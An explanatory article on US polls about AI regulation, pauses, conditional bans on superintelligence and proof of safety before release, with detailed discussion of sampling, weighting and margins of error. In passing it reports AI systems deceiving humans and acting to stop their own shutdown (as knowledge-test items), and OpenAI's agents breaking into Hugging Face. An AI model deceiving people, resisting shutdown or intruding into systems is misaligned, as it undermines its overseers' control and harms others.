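# Public Opinion on AI Regulation and Superintelligence: What Surveys Show about Pauses, Bans and Proof of Safety

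## What do these surveys ask, and how are they carried out?

Surveys on artificial intelligence measure, among other things, how far people want governments and companies to restrain it. American pollsters were asking such questions by 2017 and have asked many more since 2023. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list kept by the research group AI Impacts, included 45 surveys by January 2024. Many of the newer questions concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance in almost all cognitive tasks. Some pollsters call it superhuman AI. Several leading companies have said they intend to build it.

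Pollsters have asked the public about at least five different proposals. News reports tend to summarize the answers as support for "regulation" or "a ban", which loses much of the detail.

### Five proposals

- Slowing development. Companies go on building more capable systems, but less quickly. Pollsters seldom specify how much less quickly, or who would see to it.
- A pause of fixed length. Some kind of development stops for a stated time, usually six months, and may then resume whatever anyone has learnt in the meantime.
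- A conditional ban. Nobody may develop a certain kind of AI until its safety has been shown. Evidence ends the ban, and there is no date.
- A permanent ban. Nobody may develop it, whatever the evidence.
- Pre-deployment proof of safety. Developers may build a system but may not release it until they have shown that it is safe. The usual comparison is with medicines, which a company may make and test long before it may sell them.

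The conditional ban and pre-deployment proof sound alike, but the ban requires proof of safety before a system is built, while pre-deployment proof requires it only before release. People who fear that a system could do harm while still in the laboratory will think that proof before release comes too late. The conditional ban will seem self-defeating to those who think safety can be shown only by testing a finished system, because it forbids building the system to be tested.

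Dana, an invented respondent, is a 52-year-old nurse who thinks AI is moving too fast and wants development to slow down. She opposes a six-month pause because she doubts that anybody would learn enough in that time to make it worthwhile. She supports a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it, but she opposes a permanent ban because her mother has Parkinson's disease and such a system might one day help cure it. She takes it for granted that AI should be proven safe before release, since her hospital would not use a drug without such proof. A pollster would count Dana as for or against restriction depending on the question, even though she answered honestly each time.

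Real samples divide in a similar way. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution. According to AI Impacts' summary, 72% wanted to slow AI down, 65% supported making developers demonstrate safety before release, and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research. So at least 23% of the sample wanted AI slowed but did not back the pause. These gaps can't be attributed to the proposals alone, because the questions were also asked differently. The question on slowing set it against speeding up, respondents read brief arguments before the one on safety, and only the question on the pause included the words "legally enforced". Support for an outright ban was lower in a March 2023 survey by the firm Public First, where 24% thought "banning new research into AI" was a good idea and 48% thought it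 was a bad one.

### Where the proposals came from

Pollsters took the six-month pause from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That aim resembles the condition in a conditional ban, but the letter does not make the end of the pause depend on reaching it.

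The Future of Life Institute's open letter requested a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not mean to halt all AI research or take existing products off the market. Journalists used looser language from the start. Kahn (2023), writing in *Fortune* a week after the letter's date, referred to a "moratorium", while the article's caption used "pause" and its web address used "ban". YouGov was asking Americans about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" by 3 April.

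The best-known conditional ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". It does not specify how broad the consensus must be or who would measure the buy-in. The second condition makes polls evidence on whether the prohibition should end, and the institute released a poll of its own with the Statement.

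People disagree about whether to call this a ban. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, who denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) calls it a ban without qualification in the headline. Its opening sentence says the ban lasts until the technology "can be deployed safely", which shifts the focus from development to release. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The press release describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the preamble to the Statement uses "essentially all".

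### How a national poll is made

To estimate what a whole country thinks from one or two thousand interviews, a pollster must first decide how to find people to interview. Most surveys about AI use a panel, a group of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires from time to time. The most important feature of a panel is how its members joined.

In a probability panel, the pollster chooses whom to invite. NORC, a research institution at the University of Chicago, draws households at random from a list that covers about 97% of American households, and recruits them by mail, by telephone and sometimes in person. For each poll, it draws a random sample of the panel's members. The Associated Press and NORC run a joint polling centre, AP-NORC, that uses this panel. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that, for a July 2026 poll, the household recruitment rate was 24.9% and 29.7% of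 the members invited completed the survey, for a cumulative response rate of 7.4%.

People choose to join an opt-in panel, for instance by answering an advertisement that offers a reward for taking surveys. The company then fills quotas by age, sex, race and education. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that YouGov, whose name appears on many AI polls, builds its samples from an opt-in panel. A few pollsters use no panel. According to Fox News (2026), its pollsters draw about 1,200 people at random from a national list of registered voters and reach them by telephone or text message.

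Whatever the source, the raw sample will not match the country's population, so the pollster weights it. If people under 30 make up 10% of the respondents and 20% of the population, each of them counts twice. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in 2024. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster includes. If people who join survey panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, the weights will not remove that difference, which could affect the results of a survey about AI.

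Comparisons with government data give the best evidence of how much less accurate opt-in samples are. For Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, researchers gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults in three probability panels and three opt-in samples in 2021, then compared the results with official data on 28 subjects such as health, work and voting. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults aged 18 to 29, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 11.2 points on the 25 subjects with official figures by age. However, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that they contain too many politically engaged people.

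Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who rush through surveys for the reward and say yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered "Yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Many AI polls describe a restriction and ask whether the respondent supports it, so a careless "Yes" counts as support for regulation.

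Software can now produce careless survey answers in large numbers. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, its head of survey methods, Courtney Kennedy, estimates that someone running five automated accounts, each taking about 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in polls. The same person would make about $22 on Pew's own panel, where people can't sign themselves up and members take fewer than two surveys a month. *Opt-in Online Research*, a conference talk by the pollster Gary Langer (2026), cites recent measurements, including one in which researchers found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of responses on most of the panels they tested and in 41% on another.

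Opt-in polls can still be useful on this subject. Kennedy says that opt-in and probability samples may give similar results when the aim is to measure the opinion of all adults, and that opt-in samples go wrong mainly on young adults and on rare beliefs or behaviour. A widely shared opt-in poll in 2023 suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a probability sample, it found very few who did. So an opt-in estimate of how many Americans want AI slowed deserves more trust than one of how many people under 30 want it abolished.

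### What the margin of error means

The margin of error answers a narrow question: how far might a result lie from the true figure only because chance brought these people into the sample and not others? Take AP-NORC's poll of 24–28 September 2026, in which 64% of adults thought that AI was developing too quickly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives 2,140 respondents and a margin of ±2.9 points. If NORC had simply drawn 2,140 adults out of a hat, the margin would be

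1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,140) ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 points.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for an evenly split public, where sampling error is largest. The square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. Multiplying by 1.96 widens the range enough to include the true figure in 95 samples out of 100.

AP-NORC's margin of 2.9 points is larger than the 2.12 points that simple random sampling would give because weighting and panel design reduce precision. When some respondents count more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people. If half of 100 respondents count 1.5 times and the other half 0.5 times, the weights still add up to 100, but the sample is only as precise as one of about 80 equally weighted people (the square of the sum of the weights, 10,000, divided by the sum of their squares, 125). Variance is proportional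 to the square of the margin, so the September poll's variance is (2.9 / 2.12)², or about 1.9 times what simple random sampling would give. Its 2,140 respondents therefore provide as much information as a simple random sample of about 1,140.

Statisticians call that ratio the design effect. Some pollsters report it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults and gives a design effect of 1.68, which makes it about as precise as a simple random sample of 790. Others seem to leave it out. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey that the Future of Life Institute published with its Statement, reports a margin of error of ±2.2 points for 2,000 weighted interviews. The formula gives the same figure without a design effect, so the true margin is probably wider.

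Smaller groups have wider margins of error. In AP-NORC's July poll, the margin was 3.7 points for all adults, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. The margin is also wider for a change between two polls than for either poll alone. If AP-NORC had asked the same question in its July and September polls, the margin on the change would have been √(3.7² + 2.9²), or about 4.7 points, so a four-point rise could have been due to chance.

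A margin of sampling error isn't valid for an opt-in sample, because nobody knows each person's chance of taking part. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, says the margin does not apply to such polls. Companies publish one anyway, as CBS News did when it gave ±2.7 points for a YouGov poll of 2,064 adults on AI in May 2026. The association's code allows a measure of precision for such samples if the pollster describes the model behind it and how the assumptions were checked, and readers can learn little from the figure without that description.

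Even on the best probability panel, the margin of error covers only the error from random sampling. It leaves out several other sources of error. Some households are missing from the list. Most people invited do not answer, and they may differ from those who do. People may answer an interviewer differently than they would on a screen, or they may misread the question, or its wording may be slanted. According to AAPOR's guide, nobody can measure the total error. Elections give a rough idea of it, because polls can be compared with the results. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, did this for 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. He puts the real uncertainty at roughly double the stated margin. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets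 New Scrutiny* (2020), the political scientist Joshua Clinton advises his students to at least double it. Some of the election error comes from guessing who will vote, which does not affect a survey of all adults. However, there is no result against which to check a poll on superintelligence.

### Four things to look up

Most of what a reader needs stands in the topline, the published list of a survey's exact questions with the overall percentages.

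AP and NORC fund their own polls. AI Impacts warns that the organisations behind several other polls, including the think tank Data for Progress, may have an agenda and may decide whether to publish after seeing the results. A sponsor with an agenda also chooses the questions, though its poll can still be honest.

What was the exact question? "Slow", "pause" and "prohibit" are different proposals, and so are "develop" and "release". A headline seldom preserves the distinction.

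Surveys differ in whether their results show undecided respondents. When Pew asked about the speed of AI in February 2026, it offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In the topline from CBS News (2026), 18% say AI will increase the number of jobs, 65% say it will decrease the number, and 17% say it will have no effect. These figures add up to 100%, so the undecided do not appear. The order of the answers can also matter, so Pew Research Center (2026) reverses the first two for some respondents on a question about AI in daily life.

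Some surveys gave respondents information or arguments before asking for their views. YouGov's April 2023 survey found 69% in favour of a six-month pause among people who had just read a message supporting one; a follow-up that month, with some questions modified, found 58%. In the Bryson Gillette survey, respondents judged the benefits and risks of superhuman AI after reading a description of it, which few Americans will have done before forming a view. They read that many AI researchers expect the step from expert-level AI (the survey's term for autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across many tasks) to superhuman AI to take perhaps only months or weeks. They also read that proponents point to "enormous benefits" and critics to "extreme risks".

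## Where does the figure come from that 64% oppose superhuman AI until it is proven safe?

The 64% is the sum of two answers to one question in the survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. Of the 2,000 American adults surveyed, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% thought developers should wait for confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives both numbers. The article appeared in Transformer, an online publication about AI, and discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

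The 34% and the 30% both oppose building superhuman AI now, but only the 34% oppose it "until it is proven safe". Dana, the invented nurse, is in that group. If a trusted body confirmed that superhuman AI was safe, the 34% would have their condition met, but the 30% would still object. Another 32% gave more permissive answers. Together with the 34%, they make up the 66% of adults who did not rule out superhuman AI for good, about the same share as the 64% who oppose developing it now.

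The difference between the two groups of opponents depends on how much evidence the 34% would demand. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks developers can at most reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Someone who shared that doubt and still insisted on proof would in effect oppose superhuman AI forever. thezvi also relays an exchange about the institute's Statement on Superintelligence. The policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have stayed silent if it had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He was concerned by "until proven safe" because he did not understand how existing research could proceed under that condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied that the drafters had probably meant it as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

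### What respondents read and rated

Bryson Gillette contacted people by text message and through a panel, and they answered online. The firm says it selected all of them at random. It does not name the panel, explain how its members joined or give a response rate, so it is safer to treat the survey as an opt-in poll.

The published Bryson Gillette results are slides arranged by topic, with no questionnaire. *Appendix B* of a 2018 survey of Americans by GovAI, an AI policy research group, reproduces the survey text as respondents saw it. The Bryson Gillette slides do show that respondents read or heard a description of each kind of AI before rating it. The policy questions appear later in the slides and may also have come later in the interview.

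The survey describes expert-level AI as able to carry out a research project from start to finish, diagnose and treat patients as well as a specialist, run a company's strategy for years and learn new skills, all without supervision. It names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies working on it. Superhuman AI is described as AI that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples include inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems, a mix that most readers would find partly appealing and partly alarming.

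Respondents then rated 25 reasons, 13 for developing the two kinds of AI and 12 against. For expert-level AI, they rated the benefits more highly than the risks. 83% saw curing diseases as a good reason to develop it, and 75% said the same of better access to education and health care, while no more than 64% saw any one risk as a good reason not to. For superhuman AI, they rated benefits and risks about equally. Solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it for 67%, while 66% saw possible human extinction as a good reason not to, and the same share said this of systems becoming impossible to control.

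The summary of Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) names extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power as the top reasons against development. The ranking means little, because all six risks of superhuman AI scored between 61% and 66%. A majority accepted each risk as a serious reason, including some that get far less publicity than extinction.

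Respondents rated risks on a scale from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to count. Others may have lost track of the double negative and used "bad" to describe extinction itself. If many made that mistake, the ratings understate how worried people were.

The survey also asked for forecasts. About half of adults thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", wording that suggests the answer. 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and only 23% expected governments or technical limits to prevent it.

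### How the answers divide

Bryson Gillette sorted people into three groups by how they thought developers should proceed. It described people who chose "never" or "only after confirmation" as "not bought in" to continued development under current conditions. It described those who accepted development through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible, as "bought in". It called a middle group "ambiguous".

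| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Remainder | 4% | 4% |

The figures for normal business processes come from subtracting the 5% from each "bought in" total, so rounding could shift them by a point. The remainder were probably people who were not sure. The slides give some inconsistent figures for expert-level AI. The opening summary puts the "bought in" share at just under one in ten, while the detailed results put it at 17%, and the "not bought in" share appears as both 56% and 57%.

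Opposition is only seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, but nearly twice as many people would never allow superhuman AI to be developed, and fewer would allow it once it is proven safe. Many respondents seem to have thought that a safety test that might be enough for an expert-level system would not be enough for a superhuman one.

Most people who opposed superhuman AI under current conditions did not accept expert-level AI under those conditions either. Only 18% of these opponents, or about 12% of all adults, were "ambiguous" or "bought in" about expert-level AI. The rest make up roughly half of all adults. The Statement on Superintelligence would not restrict expert-level systems, so this evidence suggests that much of the public would go further than the Statement does.

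Most people who opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions still saw a use for it. Since 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it and 57% were against developing it under current conditions, at least 40% must have held both views (83 + 57 − 100).

### The other 64%

A different item in the survey happened to give the same number. Respondents said whether they supported several approaches to advanced AI, and 64% strongly or somewhat supported an "immediate pause" on development until the technology is proven safe.

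The two results are easy to confuse, but they measure different things. The pause item concerned "advanced AI" in general, while the headline figure concerns only superhuman AI. People could support a pause alongside any number of other approaches, whereas the question behind the headline figure placed each person in one position. The two majorities also need not be the same people. Two groups that each make up 64% of a sample must share at least 28% of it (64 + 64 − 100), but the totals don't show whether the overlap is larger.

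The subgroups suggest that the overlap is far from complete. The pause was the second most popular approach among people who knew least about what AI can do, but it did not make the top three among those who knew most. Yet those who knew most were the most likely to oppose superhuman AI under current conditions. This is hard to explain if both items measured the same opinion, though it isn't conclusive because these are rankings, not levels of support.

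Writers have also changed the wording of the headline result. Bryson Gillette describes people who want development only after "confirming" that the technology can be controlled and made safe. Hardin's press release gives the condition as "scientific agreement". Nolan (2025) uses "provably safe and controllable" in the *Fortune* article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. These conditions differ, since a person might accept a year of successful tests as confirmation but not as proof, and might trust a government inspector without waiting for scientists to agree.

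thezvi goes a step further and reads the poll as "64% agreement" with the Statement itself. The published results contain no sign that Bryson Gillette put the Statement's text to anyone, and no sign of a question about its condition of public buy-in. People who answered "never" would presumably support the prohibition but not the terms for lifting it. The poll is good evidence that most respondents shared the Statement's immediate aim, and weak evidence about its two conditions.

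### Majorities for rival approaches

The other widely quoted figure is that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, while only 12% opposed it. About as many supported regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". Software-style regulation came third, ahead of the immediate pause, so its support must have been between 64% and about 73%.

These proposals conflict. Companies cannot develop advanced AI slowly under heavy regulation and also stop developing it immediately, and most software in the United States is sold without the prior approval that medicines need. Yet at least 37% of adults must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause (73 + 64 − 100), and at least about 37% must have supported both the pharmaceutical and software models. These are minimums, so the true overlaps are probably larger.

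Such answers can be consistent. Someone who thinks AI has too few rules might support all four policies because each seems better than the present situation. A respondent could also want a pause first and slow development afterwards. The totals are therefore weak evidence of which policy people would choose. It would be a mistake to quote the 73% as a rejection of a pause, or the 64% as a preference for a pause over regulation.

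The order of preference varied between groups. Heavily regulated development came first among Democrats and Republicans, but the pharmaceutical model came second for Democrats and the software model second for Republicans. Men ranked the software model first. The pause was among the top three choices for women and people without a college degree, and the second choice for households earning less than $50,000 a year and people who had never used AI tools.

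Support for unrestricted development is the hardest result to square with the headlines. The slides list the groups most in favour:

- people who work in AI or machine learning, 52%
- people who say they have advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 46%
- technology workers, 39%
- people who use AI every day, 39%
- people with low scores on the survey's test of what AI can do, 39%

Since these were the most favourable groups, support for unrestricted development among all adults must have been below 39%. It must also have been at least about 6%, because the least informed group, the low scorers, made up 15% of the sample and 39% of them supported it.

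The enthusiasm of AI workers needs careful interpretation. They are rare in the population, so a sample of 2,000 can't contain many of them. If it had 100, the margin from sampling alone would be about ten points. Heavily regulated development was their favourite approach, so it must have had at least as much support among them as unrestricted development, and some of them must have supported both. Low scorers also favoured heavily regulated development most. Among them, 39% supported unrestricted development of "advanced AI", but only 23% accepted developing superhuman AI quickly or through normal business. At least 16% of low scorers must therefore have supported the former without choosing either permissive answer for superhuman AI.

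Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, may explain some of this. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in another American survey, 71% said they supported government regulation to slow AI when asked about support, and 37% said they opposed it when asked about opposition, for a total of 108%. The table of answers on superhuman AI is better evidence than the separate totals for each approach because people had to pick one course, which avoids this problem.

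### Do only 5% support the status quo?

Hardin writes that only 5% of Americans "support the current status quo of unregulated development", and quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Nolan repeated both claims.

The 5% chose "as quickly as possible", which the Future of Life Institute says describes the status quo because leading companies openly declare that they are racing. That is open to argument. Companies that build what they like, at their own speed, under ordinary commercial law are also developing AI "through normal business processes", and another 11% accepted that for superhuman AI. Counting both answers raises support for the status quo to 16%, which is still a small minority but about three times the published figure.

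Tegmark's 95% is everyone except the 5% who chose the fastest option. It includes the 30% who said never, the 34% who wanted confirmation first, the 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as "ambiguous", the 11% who were content with normal business, and the remaining 4%. Saying that they "don't want a race" attributes that view to people who may have had none, and to others who would let companies compete as they do in any industry. The 30% and 34% who chose an answer against current development add up to 64%.

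The survey's item on unrestricted development also contradicts Transformer's report that 5% are "in favour of unregulated development". "Unregulated" is closer in meaning to "unrestricted" than to "as quickly as possible". Low scorers who supported unrestricted development make up about 6% of all adults, so total support must be higher, possibly much higher.

None of this shows that Americans are content with how companies are developing AI. Even with opponents counted as narrowly and supporters as broadly as the superhuman AI question allows, 64% were against development under current conditions and 32% were for it or in between.

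### Does knowing more make people more cautious?

People who knew more about what AI can do were more opposed to superhuman AI under current conditions. Among high scorers on the knowledge test, 72% were opposed, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. The high group made up 24% of the sample (about 480 people) and the low group 15% (about 300). With simple random sampling, the difference between groups of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The gap is 23 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

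For expert-level AI, the slides list 71%, 58% and 45% opposed in the three groups, but the 71%, for high scorers, looks like a mistake. The same column lists 20% of high scorers as "ambiguous" and 18% as "bought in", which brings the total to 109%. Weighting the three groups by size gives 59% opposed overall, while the survey reports 57%. Changing the 71% to 62% would fix both problems and reduce the difference between high and low scorers from 26 points to 17. The figures for superhuman AI pass both checks.

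Bryson Gillette concludes that the more adults know about current AI, the more readily they recognise its risks and the more they support strong regulation. On this reading, learning about AI makes people cautious. High scorers also saw benefits in the technology, which counts in favour of this idea. Among them, 91% thought curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. But 79% of high scorers also thought possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers, and on balance high scorers opposed development under current conditions.

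The test may also partly measure concern about AI rather than general knowledge. Respondents had to say which things AI can already do, and two of the correct answers were that AI can deceive humans and that it can act to stop people from shutting it down. Fewer than half knew about deception, and fewer still knew about resisting shutdown. The people most likely to know are those who follow news about the dangers of AI, and many of them were presumably worried already. Higher scorers may therefore be more opposed partly because they were already more concerned.

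High scorers were also older and better educated than low scorers. Among high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had been to college. Among low scorers, 36% were under 35 and 78% had no college education. Opponents of superhuman AI were also older than average, so age may explain part of the gradient. Some low scorers may have answered carelessly, which would lower their test scores and scatter their opinions across the options. About 8% of low scorers fell outside all three groups on superhuman AI, compared with 2% of high scorers.

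By other measures, people with more expertise were more supportive. Supporters of superhuman AI were more likely than opponents to say they had advanced or expert knowledge, and 55% of opponents said they had only basic knowledge or none. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* found that, in the 2018 survey, people with programming or computer science experience were more supportive of developing machines that outperform typical humans at most work. Many of these people are familiar with AI, and that did not make them more cautious, though some may exaggerate their knowledge, and those who build a technology may favour it because they like it or earn a living from it.

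The survey cannot show which explanation is right, because it measured knowledge and opinion at the same time. Bryson Gillette could partly check this with the existing answers by rescoring the test without the items on deception and shutdown, then comparing people of the same age and education. Researchers could test the explanations properly by giving a randomly chosen half of a sample information about AI and measuring whether their views changed.

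## Do Americans want companies to prove that AI is safe before releasing it?

Most Americans say yes when asked directly. In September 2025, the Bullfinch Group polled 2,000 adults online for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. It asked whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". According to Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. Among the 1,700 registered voters in the sample, 79% said yes.

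When the same people were asked to choose between oversight and speed, 54% thought it more important to have "more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress", 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. Since 76% wanted companies to have to prove safety, at least 22% of adults wanted that proof but did not choose slower progress under more oversight. Some of them may have expected companies to prove safety without government oversight or without delay.

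### Four kinds of rule

Rules on release differ in what has to happen before a system reaches the public.

- Testing. Somebody must test or review the system first. The rule may not state what follows from a bad result.
- Independent standards. The company must meet requirements that it did not write for itself.
- Government approval. Officials can refuse. Under a strict version nothing comes out until they agree, and under a weaker one they may block a release if they find a risk.
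- Proof. The company must show that the system is safe, so inconclusive evidence counts against release.

Three organisations each asked their respondents about several rules, which allows a fairer comparison of the rules than comparing separate polls. The AI Policy Institute, the advocacy group behind the July 2023 YouGov poll, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions. A week later, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults at its own expense. Its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) says the company recruits some panel members by random mail and text message and others online.

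In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels. It gave them a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before asking their opinion. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material. The questions on testing in the program's report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concern AI that makes decisions about people in areas such as health care, banking, hiring and welfare, so the answers may not apply to the most powerful general systems.

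Two more polls were conducted in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The results appear in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Inquire, a firm run by a Republican pollster, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio on 19–22 October, two weeks before the midterm elections. Inquire did not disclose in its memo who paid for the survey, according to Stanciuc's *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (2026).

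| Kind of rule | What respondents judged | Survey | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Government experts test the most advanced models for national security risks | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 23% |
| Testing | Companies must submit advanced models for government review before release (the alternative was voluntary review) | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 22% |
| Testing | Companies must test their most powerful systems before release | AI Policy Institute | 71% | 13% |
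| Testing | Government safety testing before deployment | Inquire, in Stanciuc | 85% Iowa, 87% Ohio | not given |
| Testing | Independent evaluators must review the most powerful systems before deployment | Verasight | 89% | 11% |
| Independent standards | The government sets standards and checks them (the alternative was company-led standards) | AI Policy Institute | 62% | 24% |
| Independent standards | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% | 9% |
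| Government approval | Formal review before wide release, introduced as similar to the review of new drugs (the alternative was light-touch oversight) | AI Policy Institute | 68% | 20% |
| Government approval | AI that makes decisions about people must pass a government test before use | Program for Public Consultation | 79% | not given |
| Government approval | The federal government may block a system found to pose a risk | Verasight | 80% | about 20% |
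| Proof | Companies must prove their systems safe before release | Demand Progress | 76% | 12% |

Two other well-known majorities supported something weaker than anything in the table, because they endorsed no particular rule. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23% preferred speed despite the risk of mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 91% of baby boomers chose the slower course, compared with 63% of millennials.

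In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, 80% of respondents favoured maintaining "rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall note in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

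### Does support fall as the demand hardens?

The table shows no steady decline. More people supported requiring proof of safety than government testing for national security risks, a much milder rule. But many of the differences come from how the pollsters asked. Verasight offered four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, and none for the undecided. The AI Policy Institute usually showed people an argument on each side and let them say they were not sure.

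In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results, 89% wanted independent review, and slightly fewer, 80%, would let the federal government block a release. Strong support for the three measures was 55%, 53% and 45%, respectively. So about one in ten adults seems to have supported scrutiny but not a government veto.

The Maryland respondents showed no such reluctance. 74% favoured requiring companies to disclose how they trained a system if the government asks, 78% favoured government audits of systems already in use, and 79% favoured a test that a system must pass before use. Respondents had read opposing arguments, which majorities of 59% to 69% found convincing. At least 38% must have found even the least persuasive of these arguments convincing and still favoured the test (59 + 79 − 100). In 2024, when the researchers first asked, 81% favoured it. This is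 good evidence that support for a pass-or-fail test can persist after people hear the objections presented fairly, at least for AI that decides on loans and jobs.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% supported a bill that would require companies to test their systems, while 59% supported the milder option of government testing already under way. The gap may reflect doubts about the government more than a preference for compulsory rules, because companies would run the tests under the bill, while the existing arrangement relies on "government experts".

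Support fell much further when the rule applied to development. When the choice was between mandatory safeguards and no regulation, 78% chose safeguards and 8% chose no regulation. When it was between no regulation and a ban on building more powerful systems until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Among Republicans, 77% chose the safeguards over no regulation and 56% chose the ban over no regulation. Among Democrats, the figures were 82% and 73%. When people chose between the safeguards and the ban, 66% preferred the safeguards and 21% the ban. Unlike the safeguards, the ban both demands proof and forbids building, and it is impossible to tell from the survey which of these put people off. The Bullfinch result suggests that it was not mainly the word "prove".

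The institute presents these majorities as holding up across different wordings, and AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* similarly reports that respondents in states with competitive Senate races preferred safeguards to no regulation, 81% to 6%. It says it used split-sample experiments, in which randomly chosen groups get different wordings. But its toplines don't mark any AI question as asked of only part of the sample, so the same people probably answered most of the versions in a row, and some may simply have stuck to the side they had just taken.

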